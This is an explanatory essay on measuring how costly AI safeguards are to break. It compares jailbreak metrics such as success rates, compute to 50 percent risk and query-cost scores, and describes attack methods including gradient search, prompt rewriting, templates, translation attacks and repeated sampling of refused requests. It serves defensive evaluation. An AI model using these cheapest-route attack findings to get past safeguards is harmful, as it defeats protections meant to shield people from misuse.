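Some steps should stay expensive because the work isn't done on a computer. Suppose an attack requires $1,000 of tedious analysis and $200 for someone to visit a building. If AI cuts the cost of the analysis by 99 percent, the total falls from $1,200 to $210. Even if the analysis were free, the attack would still cost $200, and an attacker with 1,000 targets would still have to pay for 1,000 visits.

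Checks on identity and consent can work similarly. A security key may require its owner to touch it, and an attacker can't replace that touch with faster software. If a bank requires two employees to approve a large transfer, the attacker has to deal with a second person. The NCSC recommends *passkeys*, which replace passwords with a secret stored on the user's device, partly because of this kind of step.

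These steps can still become easier to get past. An attacker can buy an account that has already passed an identity check, and the price may fall if AI helps sellers forge documents. They can also ask a person for consent under false pretences, and a model can write a thousand different requests as easily as one. A second approver adds little protection if they approve whatever the first approver sends.

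The attacker may also find a flaw that lets him skip the step. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found flaws in web applications that let a stranger log in without the password or the two-factor code. On those sites, the attacker no longer needed the code from the owner's phone, even though stealing it was as hard as before.

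## How should the strength of a deterrent defense be measured and stated?

Testers have measured AI safeguards in dollars, expert hours, queries and attack success rates. The most common measure, the success rate, can hide large differences in effort. Suppose someone asks two chatbots to write a defamatory article about a public figure. The first writes it at once, while the second refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. If testers allow ten tries, both chatbots score 100 percent, although the second took ten times as many tries to break. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that testers should also report how much effort a successful attack takes.

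A test with only one try can make a defense look stronger than it is. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open-weight model, without any jailbreak, and it refused them all. They then sent each request 100 times in exactly the same words, and an AI judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

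The result also depends on the judge. With a simpler judge, which counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, the rate after 100 tries was 100 percent. The two judges' results differed most for attacks that translate a request into a language such as Zulu and translate the answer back. Across three models, the simple judge counted 96 percent of these attacks as successes, while the AI judge counted 2.7 percent. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one model, and 31 of them only translated the request back into English.

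More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. FAR.AI's automated judge wrongly counted 2.3 percent of failures as successes. If those errors were independent, a tester who made 100 failed attempts at one request would have a 90 percent chance of recording at least one false success.

Unequal budgets can even change which attack looks stronger. On one model, an attack that rephrases the request beat one that hides it in a science-fiction story by 32 percentage points. But the first attack could collect up to 25 answers per request and the second only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack five answers, the science-fiction attack won by 50 points. (They also changed how the rephrasing attack searched, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.)

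### Plotting success against computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort by the computation an attack uses, in trillions of arithmetic operations (TFLOPs). They count computation by the target model, any model that helps the attacker write prompts, and the judge. For each limit on the number of queries, they record the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded and the average computation per request. Plotting the success rate against the average computation gives a *risk-compute curve*.

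Their *compute to 50 percent risk* is the lowest average computation at which the attack succeeds on at least half the requests. If every request took as many queries as the defamatory article and each query took 4 TFLOPs, the measure would be 4 TFLOPs for the first chatbot and 40 for the second.

The whole curve of attack success against budget can matter, because the model that is safer at a small budget may be weaker at a large one. This happened when another model repeatedly rewrote the prompts sent to Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and to a version of it with extra safety training. The original was harder to break at low budgets, but the safety-trained version was harder to break at higher ones. A defender worried about casual attackers might therefore choose the original, while one worried about determined attackers might choose the safety-trained version.

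Ehghaghi and colleagues record the cost of an attack as infinite if it never reaches a 50 percent success rate. A model can still be unsafe when the cost is infinite. In one such case, the attack succeeded on 42 percent of the requests within ten queries, so an attacker who wanted help with one of those requests would have got it.

### An attacker can take the cheapest route

The table gives the compute needed to reach 50 percent risk for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The first attack, a gradient search, uses the model's internal calculations to adjust a string of characters added to the request, so it requires a copy of the model. In the second attack, another model rewrites the prompt after each failure. The third attack puts the request into ready-made templates chosen at random.

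| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 20.0 TFLOPs | 399.7 TFLOPs | 20 times |
| Rewriting by another model | 15.5 TFLOPs | 38.9 TFLOPs | 2.5 times |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 TFLOPs | 22.8 TFLOPs | 2.8 times |

The compute needed to break a defense is the least that any working attack requires, so making the other attacks harder doesn't raise it. An attacker who can choose would use the templates on either model, and the larger model raises the compute he needs only from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs. A developer who tested only the gradient search could claim that the larger model was 20 times harder to break. Even if the developer made the gradient search take a thousand times more compute, the attacker would still need only 22.8 TFLOPs.

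Most of the 20-fold increase also comes from the larger model's size rather than from greater resistance. The model has about 15 times as many parameters, and the computation for each step of the gradient search rises roughly in proportion, so the attack would have required many times more computation even if it had needed no extra steps.

The same rule can make a bad result less worrying. The gradient search never reached 50 percent risk on the original Qwen3-4B, but it did so at 189 TFLOPs on the safety-trained version, so the extra training had made the model weaker against this attack. However, the templates needed only 21.2 TFLOPs on the original and 24.5 on the safety-trained version, so the minimum compute needed across the tested attacks had risen slightly.

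The averages also hide differences between subjects. On the safety-trained version, the cost of the template attack varied about fivefold by subject and was much higher for harassment than for cybercrime. Help with harassment is no substitute for someone who wants help with a cyberattack, so a developer should report the cheapest attack for each kind of harm.

All these attacks take very little time in absolute terms. A full gradient search on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or at most three minutes per request. The other two attacks took 9 to 18 seconds per request. A 20-fold increase would deter hardly anyone if it only raised the time from a few seconds to a few minutes.

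An attacker's easiest route may also bypass the model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, discuss an attack that alters a medical scan so that a model misdiagnoses the patient. Someone with enough access to alter the scan unnoticed could more easily change the diagnosis in the patient's record, which a better diagnostic model would not prevent.

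### Counting queries

Computation done on the attacker's own machine can't alert the company he is attacking, but a query to its model can. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, therefore reduce the credit an attack gets for each success according to the number of queries it needed. Each request receives a score of

max(0, *S* − 0.2(*K*/*N*)²),

where *S* is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, *K* is the number of queries after the first, and *N* is the largest number of extra queries allowed. The average over all requests is the *cost-aware success rate*. They recommend reporting it alongside the ordinary rate.

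If the tester allowed ten tries, the chatbot that complies on the first try would score 100 percent and the one that complies on the tenth would score 80 percent. If the tester allowed 100 tries, the second chatbot would score 99.8 percent, although its behaviour hadn't changed. A success never counts for less than 80 percent, so a defense that forced the attacker to make hundreds of extra queries could lower the score by at most a fifth.

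When Menon and Cheng tested the rewriting attack on three models, the ordinary success rates were 17, 31 and 60 percent, and the cost-aware rates were 13.6, 24.8 and 48 percent. Each cost-aware rate is exactly four-fifths of the ordinary rate because they counted every success as taking the full 20 steps. The new cost-aware score therefore added no information about how quickly the attack worked.

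A score closer to Menon and Cheng's reasoning would multiply each success by the attacker's chance of getting that far unnoticed. If the company had a 1 percent chance of catching the attacker at each query, a success on the tenth query would count for 0.91 and one on the 250th for 0.08. To use this score, the company would need to know how often it detects attackers, which Menon and Cheng leave for later research.

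*TRACE* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the average effort per request divided by the success rate. Suppose an attacker makes an average of 2 queries per request on an undefended model and succeeds 80 percent of the time. Each success then takes 2.5 queries on average. If a defense raises the average to 9 queries per request and cuts the success rate to 15 percent, each success takes 60. The paper's robustness index is the second figure divided by the first, or 24 here. The index is useful for comparing defenses, but it doesn't show whether 60 queries are more effort than a success is worth to the attacker.

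Each of these measures leaves out some of the attacker's costs.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to 50 percent risk (Ehghaghi and colleagues) | Computation | Skill, development time, the risk of getting caught |
| Cost-aware success rate (Menon and Cheng) | Queries to the target | Skill, development time, work done away from the target |
| Cost per success (*TRACE*) | Effort in one chosen unit | Any cost that doesn't fit that unit |
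| Dollars per universal jailbreak (Timm and colleagues) | Spending on the search | Skill, building the software, bans |

Testers can leave out more of an attacker's effort than they count. The UK AI Security Institute's attack on Anthropic's classifiers cost about $330 to run but took months to develop. For a casual adversary without the finished method, those months are the main deterrent, and none of the four measures would include them. It therefore seems better to report requirements such as money and time separately than to combine them into one score.

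### What can a test without a single success prove?

By the repetition formula, the chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance that one try works. This falls to 5 percent when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If 1,000 attempts all fail, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3 percent. Timm and colleagues used the same reasoning for their lower bound of $14,200.

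A rate of 0.3 percent may still be far too high. An attacker who also made 1,000 tries at that rate would have a 95 percent chance of getting in. To show that the chance was below 1 percent, the defender would have to show a success rate below about 0.001 percent. That takes some 300,000 tries without a success, about 300 times as many as the attacker makes.

The calculation also assumes that the tries are independent and that the judge misses no successes. If the 1,000 tries were 20 rewordings of each of 50 ideas, they might provide little more evidence than 50 independent tries, which would raise the bound to about 6 percent. A judge that missed a quarter of the successes would raise the original bound from 0.3 to 0.4 percent.

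The bound covers only the kind of attack tested. FAR.AI's 67 components can form more than 100 million combinations, and Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 at random on each model. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If that sample is representative, 0.3 percent of all combinations could still work, or about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The expert's 500 combinations are also useful evidence, but the formula doesn't apply to them because they weren't a random sample. Neither set gives any bound for an adaptive attack.

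Nasr and colleagues similarly write that the most any experiment can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and that testers should try as hard as possible to break it. A failed attempt by a skilled tester who studied the defense for a month is much better evidence that the defense is strong than a thousand failures by a program that replays old jailbreaks.

### Does a defense have to hold, or only cost enough to break?

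Researchers disagree about what a defender should aim for. Nasr and colleagues, who got past all twelve defenses they tested, asked only whether each defense works, not how many resources an attack takes. They accept that a defense can rely on computation if breaking it would take more than current technology can deliver. But if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours, they say, it doesn't provide "true complexity-theoretic security", the kind a good cipher has. Ehghaghi and colleagues think defenders should aim to make attacks take enough resources to deter realistic attackers, rather than aim for perfect robustness.

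These positions partly answer different questions. Suppose eight processors, each rented at $3 an hour, can break a defense in a day, at a total cost of $576. Its designers shouldn't claim that it is as strong as a cipher. It could still deter someone who hopes to gain $100, but not someone who hopes to gain $1 million. Nasr and colleagues would probably accept this, since they recommend filters as limited protection against unsophisticated attackers.

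The two groups disagree about why earlier tests made weak defenses look strong. Ehghaghi and colleagues mainly blame testers for treating every query as equally expensive, while Nasr and colleagues blame attacks that were too weak or didn't adapt to the defense. Their evidence fits the second explanation better. On GPT-5 Mini without an added defense, the static attack never succeeded, while the adaptive search succeeded on 75 percent of the tasks. Calculating the exact cost of the static attack's failures would not have revealed this weakness.

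A cost estimate has the same problem. Testers who break a defense for $576 show that breaking it costs at most $576, because someone else may find a cheaper way. To claim that the defense deters attackers, its owner needs a minimum cost, which is much harder to establish. Ehghaghi and colleagues used three existing attacks with no more than ten queries per request, and acknowledge that adaptive attacks would probably give lower estimates of robustness. Measuring deterrence therefore requires the strong attacks that Nasr and colleagues call for, even if the goal is only to make an attack expensive.

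Whether a day of computing is enough also depends on how often attackers have to repeat it. The stricter standard seems right when many people can share one break, and the cost-based standard is more reasonable when every attacker has to do the computing again.

### What an honest claim names

Suppose a company tests a new classifier and reports the following.

*In March 2026, three professional testers spent 200 hours and $5,000 trying to get past the classifier. They knew how it worked but used ordinary customer accounts and couldn't see its scores. They made 12,000 attempts at 50 requests with five named methods, adjusting each attempt to the replies. Four attempts succeeded, each on a different request, and the quickest success took six hours.*

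The company could also say that its classifier "blocks 99.97 percent of attacks". That would be true of these attempts, but it would omit that the testers got answers to 8 percent of the requests. It also would not show whether the attackers were skilled, what they could see or how long they kept trying. Readers need all of this to judge whether the result applies to the attackers they are worried about.

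The longer statement specifies the attacker, his access, his budget, the number of attempts, the attacks tried and the date. It should also say how the testers defined success and which version and settings of the model they used. Timm and colleagues note that a model is generally harder to jailbreak when it reasons more before answering. They ran the full tests on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at the highest reasoning setting, so an attacker who chose a lower one might find it easier to get through. They tested the models only in chat, so their results don't show how well the safeguards work when a model can use tools.

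In most other respects, the FAR.AI report comes close to stating its claim well. It gives the model versions, the weeks of testing, the number and kinds of attack, and the margins of error. It also sets a minimum standard for safeguards. Timm and colleagues caution that a model that passes may still be insecure, while one that fails lacks protections that other companies already use. They can be more confident about a failure because one working attack proves a weakness.

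The date of a test matters because attackers may improve while the defense stays the same. AISI's Zero Energy network withstood every model until GPT-6 Astra, which beat it in every completed run. If a company had advertised the earlier results without a date, its claim would have become false as soon as the new model was available.

Outsiders should be able to check the claim as well. Nasr and colleagues advise designers to spend time trying to break their own defense, then make it easy for others to try. They also recommend telling human testers how the defense works, since a determined adversary may find out.

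### When is deterrence enough?

Raff and colleagues argue that many organisations can manage with a defense that a determined adversary could break. They are discussing models that sort or predict things, such as fraud detectors and spam filters. A *robust* model, one that an attacker can't easily fool, usually makes more mistakes on ordinary cases and can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train.

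Suppose the ordinary model has accuracy *A*, attacks make up a share *p* of all cases, and robust training lowers accuracy by *z*. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model does no worse on attacks than on other cases. If every mistake costs the same, the robust model is worth using, before its training costs, only when

*z* < *Ap*.

If a standard model is 95 percent accurate and attacks occur in 1 percent of cases, the robust model must be at least 94.05 percent accurate. If it loses more than about one percentage point of accuracy, it makes more extra mistakes on ordinary inputs than it prevents on attacked ones.

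This changes quickly when attacks do more damage than ordinary mistakes. If a mistake caused by an attack costs *r* times as much, the same assumptions give

*z* < *rpA* / (1 − *p* + *rp*).

The robust model can lose almost 9 percentage points of accuracy at *r* = 10, or almost 48 at *r* = 100, and still be worth using. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudulent borrower moves the money to a country that won't help recover it.

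They suggest cheaper protections, such as requiring a credit card before anyone uses the model, adding simple rules that are hard to get round, or retraining the model every few months so that old attacks stop working. A company can also check a random sample of cases by hand. If 1,000 cases include no attacks, the share of attacks is probably below 0.3 percent, and a robust model would add at most about 0.3 percentage points of accuracy if all mistakes count equally. But 0.3 percent of a million cases is still 3,000 attacks. A shop might accept 3,000 bad orders of $20 each, while a bank might not accept even one fraudulent transfer of $50 million.

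Changing the system around the model may help more than improving the model. Raff and colleagues describe criminals who used stolen photographs and faked video to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax system, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. The researchers recommend registering people in person and giving each one a cryptographic key. They found fewer alternatives for an antivirus program that attackers could buy and take apart at home, and consider a robust model one of the few workable options in that case.

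They recommend working on robustness only if an organisation is a government body or supplies one, would give a successful attacker a large reward, or provides models that other companies build into their own products. They expect this need to grow, because fooling the model will eventually become the easiest way in as companies fix their ordinary security problems.

Deterrence works best against many small harms that victims can recover from. If a shop faces 100,000 fraudulent orders a year at $50 each, a defense that stops 99 percent of them cuts its losses from $5 million to $50,000. The shop can refund its customers and learn from the 1,000 orders that got through, so it doesn't need to stop those too.

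The same 99 percent would be a poor defense against an attack that must not succeed even once. Suppose five capable groups a year try to get help with a biological weapon, and each has a 1 percent chance of success. Over ten years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 39 percent. To bring this down to 1 percent, the defender would have to cut each group's chance to about 0.02 percent. Showing that by testing alone would take around 15,000 independent campaigns without a success, each as capable as a real one. No company could run that many, so the defender would need other evidence, such as evidence of a hard limit on what the model can do or who can use it.

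A deterrent defense can also make its owner less careful. Suppose a company believes that a new filter prevents 90 percent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, so it offers a dangerous capability to ten times as many people. If attacks grow in proportion, the expected harm stays the same if the company is right about the filter, but rises fivefold if the filter prevents only half of those attacks. According to Nasr and colleagues, defenses with near-zero attack success rates on public tests are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.
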